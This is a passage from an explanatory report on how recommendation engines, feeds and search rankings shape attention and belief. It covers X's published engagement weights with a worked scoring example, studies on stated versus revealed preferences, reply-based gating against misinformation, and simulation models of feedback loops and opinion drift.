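# How recommendation engines, feeds and search rankings shape what populations attend to and believe

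## Feeds, search rankings and their users as one system

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will react to them. The items may be films on Netflix, products on Amazon, posts on Facebook or the videos YouTube lists beside the one now playing. On social media, the result is usually a feed, the stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. A feed can be chronological, ordered by time, or algorithmic, ordered by predicted reactions. The reactions a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time, are together called engagement.

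A search engine also returns a ranked list, but the user's query limits what can appear in it. Someone who searches for a bus timetable will mostly get bus timetables. A feed has no query to limit it, and in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. He adds that recommendation already drives more engagement than search.

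In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter (now X) showed users what the people they subscribed to had posted. Reshare buttons then let posts spread from person to person, well beyond the author's followers. Twitter added an algorithmically ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok's "For You" page now relies almost entirely on predicted interest, so whom a user follows hardly matters. Narayanan calls these the subscription, network and algorithmic models and notes that nearly every platform mixes them. What users see depends heavily on ranking even when a feed contains only accounts they chose, because few people reach the end of it. Instagram said that users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

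### How many people use them

Counts of social media users are rough. The *Digital 2027 Report* (Meltwater, 2026) puts the total at 5.81 billion. In April 2026, We Are Social, which produces these reports with Meltwater, counted 5.79 billion "user identities", equal to 69.9% of the world's population, but warned that identities may not be unique people. Meta alone reaches an average of 3.64 billion people a day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), though that number includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages. Facebook and Instagram each have more than 3 billion users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta still has the widest social media reach*). On an earnings call, Meta (2025) spoke of "trillions of recommendations" a day.

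The best recent figures on news use are American. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,166 US adults surveyed in August 2026 said they get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% in 2020. Facebook leads, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, followed by YouTube (34%), Instagram (23%) and TikTok (20%). TikTok has risen from 3% in 2020, while X has fallen from 15% to 10%. This shift matters when reading older research, because even a careful study of Twitter in 2020 describes a platform that now supplies news to half as many Americans as TikTok does. The figures are also self-reported, and people may differ on whether scrolling past a headline counts as getting news.

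### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

Most public worry about these systems comes in one of three phrases, which people often use as if they meant the same thing.

The American activist and writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" with a 2011 book of that title. During the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, he had asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other investment information. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information caused by personalised selection, so removing the personalisation should widen the range. Testing this means comparing what different people get for the same query, or what one person gets with personalisation on and off.

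An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views like their own, whether by choice or through an algorithm. A club or a partisan newspaper can create one without any software. To find one, researchers have to measure whose views people encounter and how often those views match their own. A high rate of agreement shows that an echo chamber exists, but not whether an algorithm or people's own choices created it.

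A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that leads a viewer to steadily more extreme content. A snapshot of a feed can't show this change over time, so researchers have to follow recommendations from one video to the next. They also have to estimate what the same viewer would have watched without the recommendations, because a person with a taste for extreme videos will find them anyway.

Echo chambers, filter bubbles and rabbit holes can easily occur separately. Someone who follows only supporters of one party in a chronological feed is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble. A personalised feed of nothing but baking videos is a filter bubble, though a politically harmless one. When recommendations lead a viewer from fitness tips to conspiracy theories, the viewer is going down a rabbit hole, but at first they encounter views quite unlike their own, which is the opposite of an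 echo chamber. Evidence that filter bubbles are rare therefore does little to settle whether rabbit holes exist.

Narayanan thinks many effects blamed on either a platform's algorithm or its users arise from the interaction of the two. He gives the example of YouTube, where some people say the algorithm pushes users into rabbit holes and others say users behave that way naturally. He compares platforms to road traffic, where adding a road to a network can slow everybody down even though the drivers and the existing roads are no worse than before. If he is right, the question of whether to blame the algorithm or its users will often have no good answer, and it makes more sense to study them together.

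### Machines with people inside them

Feeds, search rankings and their users together form what is called a social machine. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) defines this as a machine in which some of the components, each carrying out a specific subtask, are human beings. These people, called participants, interact through an interface that gives them information and restricts what they can do and how they can communicate. The term "social machine" goes back to a 1999 book by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Mark Fischetti, but such machines are older than computers. *Social Machinery and Intelligence* (Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo) gives the assembly line and the government bureaucracy as earlier examples. A clerk who completes a form for another department is working through an interface, and can do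 the job well without knowing how the department will use the form.

A social machine as a whole can have a goal that its participants do not share and may not know about. Cristianini and colleagues use "goal" to mean an outcome that the system's choices bring about more reliably than random choices would. This definition leaves open whether the system has a purpose in any richer sense.

Their clearest example is the ESP game, an online game that pairs strangers at random and shows both of them the same picture. Each player tries to guess the word the other will choose for it, and the two cannot communicate. The best way to score points is to type the most probable description, so two players looking at a photograph of a dog will both type "dog". Each match gives the operator a label for the picture, and the label is probably correct because two strangers chose it independently. The game's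 designers projected that 5,000 people playing continuously could label more than 400 million images in about a month. By playing for points, people produce a large set of labelled pictures, which researchers needed at the time to train software to recognise images.

A viewer opens YouTube to be amused or to learn how to fix a tap. YouTube records which videos the viewer watches, for how long, and which suggestions the viewer clicks or ignores. Engineers call this implicit feedback because the viewer gives it without filling in a questionnaire. A common technique for using it, collaborative filtering, recommends what people with similar histories chose. Each click gets the viewer a video and also adds to the data that determine what other viewers will see later. Cristianini and colleagues describe the system's goal as keeping people watching in order to earn advertising revenue. The system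 depends on millions of small judgements that no programmer knows how to write down as rules.

The system also influences the people it learns from. Viewers can only click on what is on the screen, so today's recommendations shape the clicks the software learns from next, creating a feedback loop. The ESP game has much less of this feedback, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog however many people play.

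Another difference is that the game's designers knew what they wanted and found rules under which selfish play would produce it. Economists call this mechanism design, and it also works for auctions. Cristianini and colleagues say nobody has a general method of turning a desired collective result into rules for the participants in a recommender system. Executives may sincerely want less outrageous content on their network and still not know which rules would bring that about. The game also collects better evidence, since agreement between two strangers is a decent sign that a label is right, while viewing time shows only how long somebody watched.

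Users can have some control over a feed when they act together and the company listens. Narayanan recounts that when Instagram moved towards a more algorithmic feed, users objected loudly enough that the company withdrew some of the changes. Cristianini and colleagues write that participants have no more control over the whole system than cogs have over a machine. That seems about right for one person on one evening, but users, unlike cogs, can complain or leave.

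### Who takes part, and what each can see

Four parts do most of the work in such a system: the ranking model, the users, the creators and the company.

The ranking model is the software that scores and orders items. Engineers set its target, which on most social platforms is some form of predicted engagement. Its data includes the recorded behaviour of enormous numbers of people, but not whether a viewer who stayed to the end was glad to have done so, unless the company asks viewers and adds their answers.

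Users want news of friends, entertainment, answers or a way to pass the time. They see their own feed or results page but not what the ranking left out or what other people see, so they have little basis for judging whether theirs is unusual.

Creators, who make the items, include teenagers with phones, newspapers, political parties and, in search, anyone who runs a website. Most want attention, and many want the income or votes it brings. They can see how each of their posts performed but seldom why. Narayanan describes a 2016 study that tried to predict retweets from a tweet's content and facts about its author. The best model explained at most half of the variation, and a model that ignored content did almost as well. Platforms also quietly reduce the reach of some posts without removing them, and a creator whose numbers drop often cannot tell whether the platform or bad luck is responsible.

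The company wants revenue, users who come back, and sometimes a reputation for doing some good. It sees far more than anyone else because it holds the records and can test changes on its own users, but it has no good way to trace how showing one post to one user affects that user's loyalty a year later, let alone public opinion. According to Narayanan, companies therefore settle for engagement, which they can measure immediately for every post. Their engineers know that engagement is a stand-in for what the companies care about.

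Outside researchers have the least access to platforms and usually have to infer how they work from their inputs and outputs. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers should study algorithms much as biologists study animals, in the environments where they operate. Source code would not be enough even if companies published it, because a learning system's behaviour also depends on its data, which its own actions may be changing. Rahwan and colleagues borrow a scheme from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who explained an animal's behaviour by its mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history. Function is the most revealing of these for feeds. They note that sites that do not optimise for engagement may lose out to sites that do. That pressure would favour engagement ranking whatever individual engineers thought of it. The researchers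 also suggest that maximising engagement may lead to filter bubbles and that these may increase political polarisation, two claims that need separate evidence.

### What a study can establish

What a system shows, how that affects people, and whether anyone intended the effect are separate questions. Amplification is how much more often an algorithm shows a kind of content than a stated baseline would. For example, a platform amplifies angry political posts if it shows them more often than a chronological feed would. Users may see these posts without becoming angrier. If they do become angrier, the company may have planned it, known about it and carried on, or had no idea. Evidence about the company's intention comes from internal documents and decisions, and measuring users' moods can't replace it.

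Most of the evidence on the other two questions comes from randomised experiments and audits. A randomised experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a feed, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the feed. An audit tests a platform from outside, often with automated accounts, known as sock puppets, that record what the platform shows them. Sock-puppet audits can reveal a great deal about what a platform shows, but they can't measure how it changes people's opinions.

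Experimenters often report their results in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people differ on an outcome. Affective polarization, for example, is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. If that gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across the population, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is a change of 2 points. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle past about 4% of the population.

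## How a feed scores and orders what it shows

When someone opens X, its software gathers posts that might interest them and predicts how likely the person is to like, repost or reply to each one. It combines the predictions into a score, removes posts that break a rule, and shows the rest roughly in order of score. Other large platforms do much the same but predict different reactions and give them different weights. Those choices largely determine what people see. X has published more about its choices than YouTube, TikTok or Reddit has.

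### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely a viewer was to click on them. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this led to clickbait thumbnails, often sexualised, all over the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time, the average time the software predicts people will spend on a video, counting zero time for anyone who ignores it.

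Suppose 30% of people shown a video with a shocking thumbnail click on it and leave after a minute, so its expected watch time is 0.3 minutes per person shown. If only 5% click on a documentary but they watch for 20 minutes, its expected watch time is one minute. Ranking by clicks puts the shocking video first, while ranking by watch time puts the documentary first, even though viewers behave the same way in both cases.

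The design that YouTube's engineers published in 2016 has two stages, one that finds candidate videos and one that ranks them. This saves a lot of computing because the software makes its most careful predictions only for videos with a reasonable chance of appearing. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* that the candidate stage uses collaborative filtering and relies more on watch time than on likes or shares, probably because people watch far more videos than they rate.

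### How X finds posts and predicts reactions

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how it worked. For each request, the software collected about 1,500 posts. About half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest from accounts the user didn't follow, which it found through the user's network and communities with similar interests. A simple statistical model called the Light Ranker narrowed the pool. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then used several thousand inputs about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to predict the probability of each kind of reaction, including likes, reposts, replies, video views and negative feedback.

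X has since replaced the models but kept the general plan. *X For You Feed Algorithm*, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI published with the newer code, says that a component called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, while another called Phoenix searches for posts from everyone else. Phoenix also predicts how the user will react to each post, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which xAI adapted from its Grok model. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the newsletter writer helloai quotes xAI as saying it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every input that engineers had designed. That probably makes individual predictions harder to explain, since no engineer decided what they should depend on.

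A high score doesn't guarantee a place in the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August 2026 code, X selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because some will fail visibility checks that run after the ranking. In *Auf GitHub*, the German technology journalist Pensler reported that the published code includes the system for filtering problematic content. X also gives new authors a bonus and tries to keep feeds from becoming monotonous. Habib and colleagues found that Reddit's default feed orders posts by weighted sampling, so a post with a higher score is more likely to come first but may still appear below one with a lower score.

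### Two posts and their scores

X turns its predictions into a score with a weighted sum:

S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and w is its engagement weight, which sets how much the reaction counts. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. Such sums are common. For example, Facebook's score combines likes, other emoji reactions, reshares and comments, and the company changed their weights in 2018.

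In 2023, X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. In one example, a user follows two people. One has posted a picture of a new puppy (post A), and the other has posted a provocative opinion about cyclists (post B). The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like post A, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply. For post B, it predicts a 2% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost and 2% of a reply. The table shows what each reaction adds to the score, first with the 2023 weights and then with a reply weight of 5.0, which X adopted in 2026. The like and repost weights stay at their 2023 values to isolate the effect of the change.

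| | A, reply weight 13.5 | B, reply weight 13.5 | A, reply weight 5.0 | B, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like | 0.0500 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0100 |
| Repost | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| Reply | 0.0675 | 0.2700 | 0.0250 | 0.1000 |
| **Score** | **0.1275** | **0.2850** | **0.0850** | **0.1150** |

The user is five times as likely to like the puppy post as the cyclist post, but the cyclist post scores more than twice as high. Cutting the reply weight to 5.0 would reduce its lead to about 35%, and X would have to cut the weight below 3 for the puppy post to rank first.

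Some weights are negative, such as the one for a user reporting a post, which was roughly -369 in the 2023 system, by helloai's account. That system gave +75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Under the 2023 weights, a one-in-2,000 chance that the user reports the post about cyclists would lower its score by about 0.18 and put it behind the puppy post. A provocative post therefore does best if it draws replies but hardly any reports.

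These scores rank posts for one user and do not measure how many people will see each post. Habib and colleagues warn that a post with double another's engagement score is unlikely to get double the reach, because reach also depends on other parts of the ranking.

### How the weights have changed

The 2023 release lacked key parameters and the data, as New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Musk had promised to keep the code up to date, but the trade publication Social Media Today noted that X never did. X released the source code for its new system on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and Musk promised further releases every four weeks.

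The working weights followed on 13 August. Li and Gao report that X had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 and given quotes, which are reposts with the user's own comment, the same weight. A like still counted 0.5. The highest-weighted reaction in the news coverage was copying a post's link. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that it counted 40 times as much as a like, which is a weight of 20, or four times that of a reply.

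X has kept changing these weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from after 24 November 2026, Peter Mick lists a like at 0.708, a reply between two people who follow each other at 20, and "not interested" at -55.72, compared with -43.2 in August. X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active because one switch is missing from the public code. He is a single enthusiast who reads the releases with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude, so his figures need checking, but they suggest that the August weights are already out of date.

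Even with a complete list of weights, outsiders could not calculate a post's score without the probabilities, which come from a model trained on X's private records. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in ranking posts was unclear.

### What is known about YouTube and TikTok

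YouTube does not publish its weights. Habib and colleagues tested its home page by performing actions such as likes, searches and subscriptions and recording how the recommendations changed. Liking and watching videos had the strongest effect on which topics appeared. X's home page changed much less in the same tests, and following an account had the largest effect there. YouTube's public documents also describe filters for low-quality or problematic videos and models that identify authoritative sources, so predicted watch time is not the only factor in what YouTube shows.

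Even less is known about how TikTok ranks videos. Narayanan describes its ranking as a combination of likes, comments and play time, and TikTok's documentation calls watching a video to the end a strong signal. Narayanan suggests this signal may explain why videos under 15 seconds still dominated after TikTok allowed longer ones. A ten-second clip is easy to finish even if it is bad. These descriptions date from 2023 and 2024, and both companies may have changed their systems since.

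### Whether people want what they react to

A ranking that learns from engagement uses revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, rather than stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, because survey answers often fail to predict what people do, and people may answer to please the researcher. On social media, however, people react quickly, often out of habit or annoyance, so a reaction may be poor evidence that they want more of the same.

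In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, so they couldn't easily tell which feed a tweet came from. For each tweet, they answered questions about its author's emotions, their own feelings and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

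The last question mattered because a difference between the two feeds alone would not have shown that the algorithm was working against users' wishes. A user may follow a columnist mainly for her angriest tweets, but the Follow button has no option to show only those. An algorithm that picks them out would then be giving the user a feed they might have chosen themselves.

Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed contained more emotional tweets and more hostility towards people's political opponents than the chronological one. Participants said its political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the ones in the chronological feed. The ranked feed made people happier, as the researchers had expected, but unexpectedly it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious. The finding about preference concerns only political tweets, so it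 does not show that people dislike what the algorithm selects in general. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the person's existing views.

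People may also claim better taste than they have. A 2023 experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually chose with ones based on what they ideally wanted to choose. People were more likely to give in to the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If that holds on real platforms, companies might have a commercial reason to consider stated preferences.

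Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include those predictions in the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve user retention. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so they are harder to predict, and engagement still carries more weight in the ranking.

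### Followed accounts, amplified posts and personal values

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead asked people what they cared about in life and checked whether their feeds reflected it (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

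In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. A language model identified which of 19 values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. For each user, they correlated this pattern with the user's own ranking of the values. A correlation of -1 means the rankings are opposite, 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

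People's values correlated moderately with those of the accounts they followed, at 0.30 on average. Their correlation with the values that X's algorithm amplified averaged -0.15, meaning that the algorithm tended to favour the posts that least reflected what people cared about. It promoted posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

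The conflict between X's feed and its users' values is weak on average and differs by party. The correlation was -0.23 for Democrats but only -0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, they found correlations of -0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for a conflict is therefore fairly good for Democrats and poor for Republicans. This difference is also relevant to the separate question of whether the feed has a political slant.

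Epstein and colleagues think replies are the likely cause. The posts that participants liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. Replies had almost no correlation with their values, at 0.06 for Republicans and -0.07 for Democrats. When a Democrat argues with posts she dislikes, the algorithm may therefore show her more of them, which gives her more to argue with.

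Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but their weight makes the explanation plausible. If 7 of a user's 100 reactions are replies, then under the 2023 weights those 7 account for between half and two thirds of the total, depending on the mix of likes and reposts among the other 93.

The direct evidence is much thinner. The analysis of people's own reactions used 961 events from 149 participants, and only about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. That is very few for estimating how Democrats and Republicans differ across 19 values. No one tested whether changing the reply weight improved the feeds, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

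Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the findings in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study's data, users' likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched their values.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let X users choose which values to promote and reordered their feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06.

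### Li and Gao's case for replies

Li and Gao take almost the opposite view of replies, treating the effort behind a reply or quote as evidence that a post is worth reading. They borrow the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Likes and reposts count as fast because they take one click. Replies and quotes count as slow because the user has to read and then write something.

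Li and Gao object to scoring posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, because enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. At the 2023 weights, 27 likes counted as much as one reply. They argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable sources, which get more of their engagement from quick reactions. They also prove that any scoring rule that treats one reaction as worth a fixed number of another ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so trying different weights is enough to rule out all such rules.

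They propose multiplying the whole score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the predicted replies and quotes:

S(gated) = S × σ((S(slow) − θ) / scale)

S(slow) is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is a threshold. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, reaching one half at the threshold, and the scale sets how steeply it rises. A post with few predicted replies loses much of its score, even if the model predicts many likes.

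Li and Gao couldn't try this on X, so they built a simulation from 40 million election-related tweets posted between May and November 2024. They labelled tweets by the websites they linked to, using a list of unreliable sites and another of mainstream news outlets. Only about 2% received a label. They trained a small version of the Heavy Ranker on the data and gave each tweet simulated views in proportion to its score. Random draws then decided how many replies, reposts, likes and quotes those views produced over 24 hours. As a check, they compared simulated and real views among the labelled tweets. Tweets linking to unreliable sites received 22.1% of these views in the simulation and 20.6% on X.

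Among real tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on tweets from unreliable sources, and 46% on tweets from reliable ones. In the simulation, the gate cut unreliable sources' share of views by up to about 8%. Changing the weights helped much less. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and about three quarters of them made unreliable sources do better relative to reliable ones. The August 2026 weights had no clear effect and barely changed the order of tweets.

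### The limits of the simulation

In Li and Gao's data, labelled tweets from unreliable sources received on average about a third as many views as those from reliable ones. The data therefore don't show the overall advantage for unreliable posts on X that the paper's title suggests. When Li and Gao write of narrowing a gap, they mean pushing unreliable sources further down relative to reliable ones. That may be a good idea, but it doesn't explain why misinformation would spread faster than the truth.

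The top 10% of tweets were the same with and without the gate, and most of the changes in rank were in the middle. The simulation gives mid-ranked tweets views in proportion to their scores, but a real user sees a few dozen posts and stops scrolling, so the effect on what people read could be smaller than 8%.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated ranker, unlike X's real system, uses no information about the person reading. It scores a tweet from 18 features of the tweet, its author and the time of day. Every reader therefore gets the same score for the same tweet, so nobody can have a feed full of posts that provoke them in particular, and the process that worries Epstein and colleagues cannot occur.

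### Whether a reply is thought or anger

The puppy and cyclist posts show why this disagreement matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the scale is 0.05, values chosen to suit the example's small numbers. With the 2023 weights, the gate cuts the puppy post's score from 0.1275 to about 0.044, because hardly anyone would reply to it. The cyclist post's score drops only from 0.285 to about 0.276, so it goes from roughly twice the puppy post's score to roughly six times. This improves the feed if people are replying because they have something worthwhile to say, but makes it worse if they are replying because the post made them furious.

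Li and Gao's own tests give some reason to suspect the second. They had an AI model rate the claims in 400 tweets and found that the gate pushed misleading tweets down slightly less than the others. They also looked at 851 tweets with Community Notes, fact-checks written by X users, nearly all of which rated the tweet as misleading. These tweets depended less on quick reactions than similar tweets without a note. One likely explanation is that people reply to false claims to correct them or argue about them. Li and Gao accept that their gate cannot detect misinformation and suggest adding a separate signal based on a tweet's text.

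Both sides could be partly right, because putting effort into a reply is different from approving of the post. Someone who writes three careful paragraphs explaining why a post is wrong has thought about it and may still not want to see more like it. A reply can also be a single insult, which takes hardly more thought than a like. Li and Gao find that longer tweets get relatively more replies and that tweets in capital letters get relatively more reposts, which partly supports their reading. But angry language barely changed the balance between replies and reposts, and it should have changed it a lot if reposts were the angry reaction and replies the thoughtful one.

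Neither study sorted replies by their content. X may have started to distinguish between replies in other ways. If Mick has read the code correctly, the extra weight for replies between people who follow each other would favour conversation among acquaintances over arguments with strangers, and the labels would take reply points away from posts designed to attract replies. He also found a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes. X calls what this rule detects "negativity", which suggests its engineers, like Li and Gao, see a high share of reposts as a bad sign.

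## How rankings, users and creators change one another

The feedback loop between a feed and the people who use it can run through the ranking's training data, users' opinions, or what creators decide to make. Researchers have studied the loops in data and opinions mostly by simulation. A large field experiment has studied creators, but it covers only part of the loop.

### A ranking that learns from its own choices

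Suppose a music app has two new songs, A and B, and one listener in ten would play either of them if the app suggested it. The app suggests whichever song has more plays so far. By luck, A gets the first play, so from then on the app suggests only A. After 1,000 suggestions, A has about 100 plays and B has none. An engineer looking at these numbers would think listeners strongly preferred A, although they still like both songs equally. The app has no data on B because it suggests only A.

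Data on users' choices mix up what users like with what an earlier ranking put in front of them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this algorithmic confounding. They simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In every round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one, partly for its value to them and partly because it was near the top of the list. The simulations compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items randomly and an ideal one that used everybody's true tastes.

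When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, similar users' choices briefly became a little more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations. When they retrained after every round, all four common recommenders made choices more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing, but users did not get items they valued more. The users who lost the most value were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. An average over all users would hide these losses, which are likely to fall hardest on people with unusual tastes, because a recommender that sums up each person in a few numbers will describe them badly.

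Choices also became more alike between users whom the researchers paired at random. This is almost the opposite of the usual worry about filter bubbles, that personalisation gives everyone a separate world. Ranking by popularity increased this similarity most, as one would expect, but the personalised recommenders increased it too.

Platforms can partly correct for the ranking's influence on clicks. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues did this by giving some clicks more weight than others in training, which made users better off and their choices less alike. The music app could also suggest song B now and then to see how listeners respond. Engineers call this exploration, and it gives up some clicks now in return for better data.

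Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when tastes change as well. In their model a user has a level of interest in each item, written μ, which can go up or down after the user sees the item. The researchers at Google DeepMind call the user's interests strongly degenerate if they move away from where they began without limit:

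‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ → ∞ as t → ∞

The double bars denote the total distance across all items. In the weak version, the distance exceeds any given limit at some point but may shrink again afterwards.

They prove that strong degeneracy follows if interest changes in steps of limited size and, once it is far enough from the middle, tends on average to move further out. This means that strong likes and dislikes must tend to grow stronger. The researchers call these "very mild conditions". They are mathematically mild, but they assume most of what is in dispute about psychology, since people also get bored. An appendix has a simpler model, μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b, in which interest stays within limits when k is between −2 and 0. A negative k means that some of the interest fades at each step.

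If interests do reinforce themselves, the design of the recommender determines how quickly they become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed its choices to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests did this faster than two standard methods that had to learn them by trial, so better predictions sped up the narrowing. Random recommendations also made the user's interests extreme, but much more slowly.

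Continual exploration and a steady supply of new items slowed or stopped the process, because no single item then came up often enough. An "item" in this model can also be a whole category, such as videos about one conspiracy theory. Real platforms have plenty of new videos, but more videos about the same theory don't add a new category to the pool.

### How far a feed could move an opinion

The same question about runaway change arises for political opinions, and a small model shows what the answer depends on. Let x(t) be a person's opinion after seeing t items, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let r be the position of the next item. Then:

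x(t+1) = x(t) + a(r − x(t)) + b(x(0) − x(t))

The number a sets how strongly an item pulls the person's opinion towards it, and b sets how strongly their original opinion, x(0), pulls it back. Suppose a = 0.05 and the feed always picks items d = 0.1 beyond the person's current opinion. Each item then pulls the opinion by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

With no anchor (b = 0), someone who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after 100 items, halfway to the end of the scale. With b = 0.05, the pull back towards the start grows as the person moves away, until it cancels the pull of the feed at a distance of ad/b = 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 from the start. Further watching does not move the person beyond that point. The table shows how far the opinion has moved for three strengths of anchor.

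| Anchor | After 20 items | After 100 items | After 200 items | Final distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| b = 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no limit but the scale |
| b = 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| b = 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the terms of Jiang and colleagues' simpler model, k equals −b, so even a weak anchor prevents unlimited drift. A person's opinion could still drift to the end of the scale, though, if the limit is there. After 20 items, a person with a weak anchor looks almost exactly like a person with none, so a short experiment could not tell them apart. Finding out which row describes real people requires measuring their opinions over a long period.

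The example also assumes that the feed keeps recommending items slightly more extreme than the viewer's current views. If the items matched those views exactly, r would equal x(t) and the views would not change. If every item sat at the same moderate position, viewers would move towards that position and stop. For viewers to drift towards an extreme, something must make the ranking favour slightly more extreme items, and audits of video recommendations try to detect this tendency.

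People may also reject an item that is too far from their own view. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) assumes that a recommendation's pull fades along a bell curve with its distance from a person's view, and that people also influence each other. At the paper's example sensitivity, a feed that recommends position 0.7 to neutral people eventually brings them to 0.7. Recommending 0.9 leaves the same people at about 0.05, because it is too far from their views to persuade them.

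This backfire depends on a questionable assumption in their equation, that people who reject a recommendation drift towards neutral. If rejection left their opinions unchanged, the population would still reach 0.9, but slowly. In both versions, tailored recommendations are a safer way to reach a chosen target, because the feed can stay close enough to each person's opinion to be persuasive. However, Grünter and colleagues assume that somebody has chosen the target, and a feed that ranks by engagement has no target opinion.

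### Polarization without a change of mind

What people read can become more extreme even if their opinions stay the same. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows this with a model of a shared list of news items. Users arrive one at a time and click on an item, favouring those near the top and usually those on their own side. Some then "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it. A click adds one point to the item's score and a highlight adds η more, where η is an engagement weight like those in X's code. The next user sees the items with the most points at the top.

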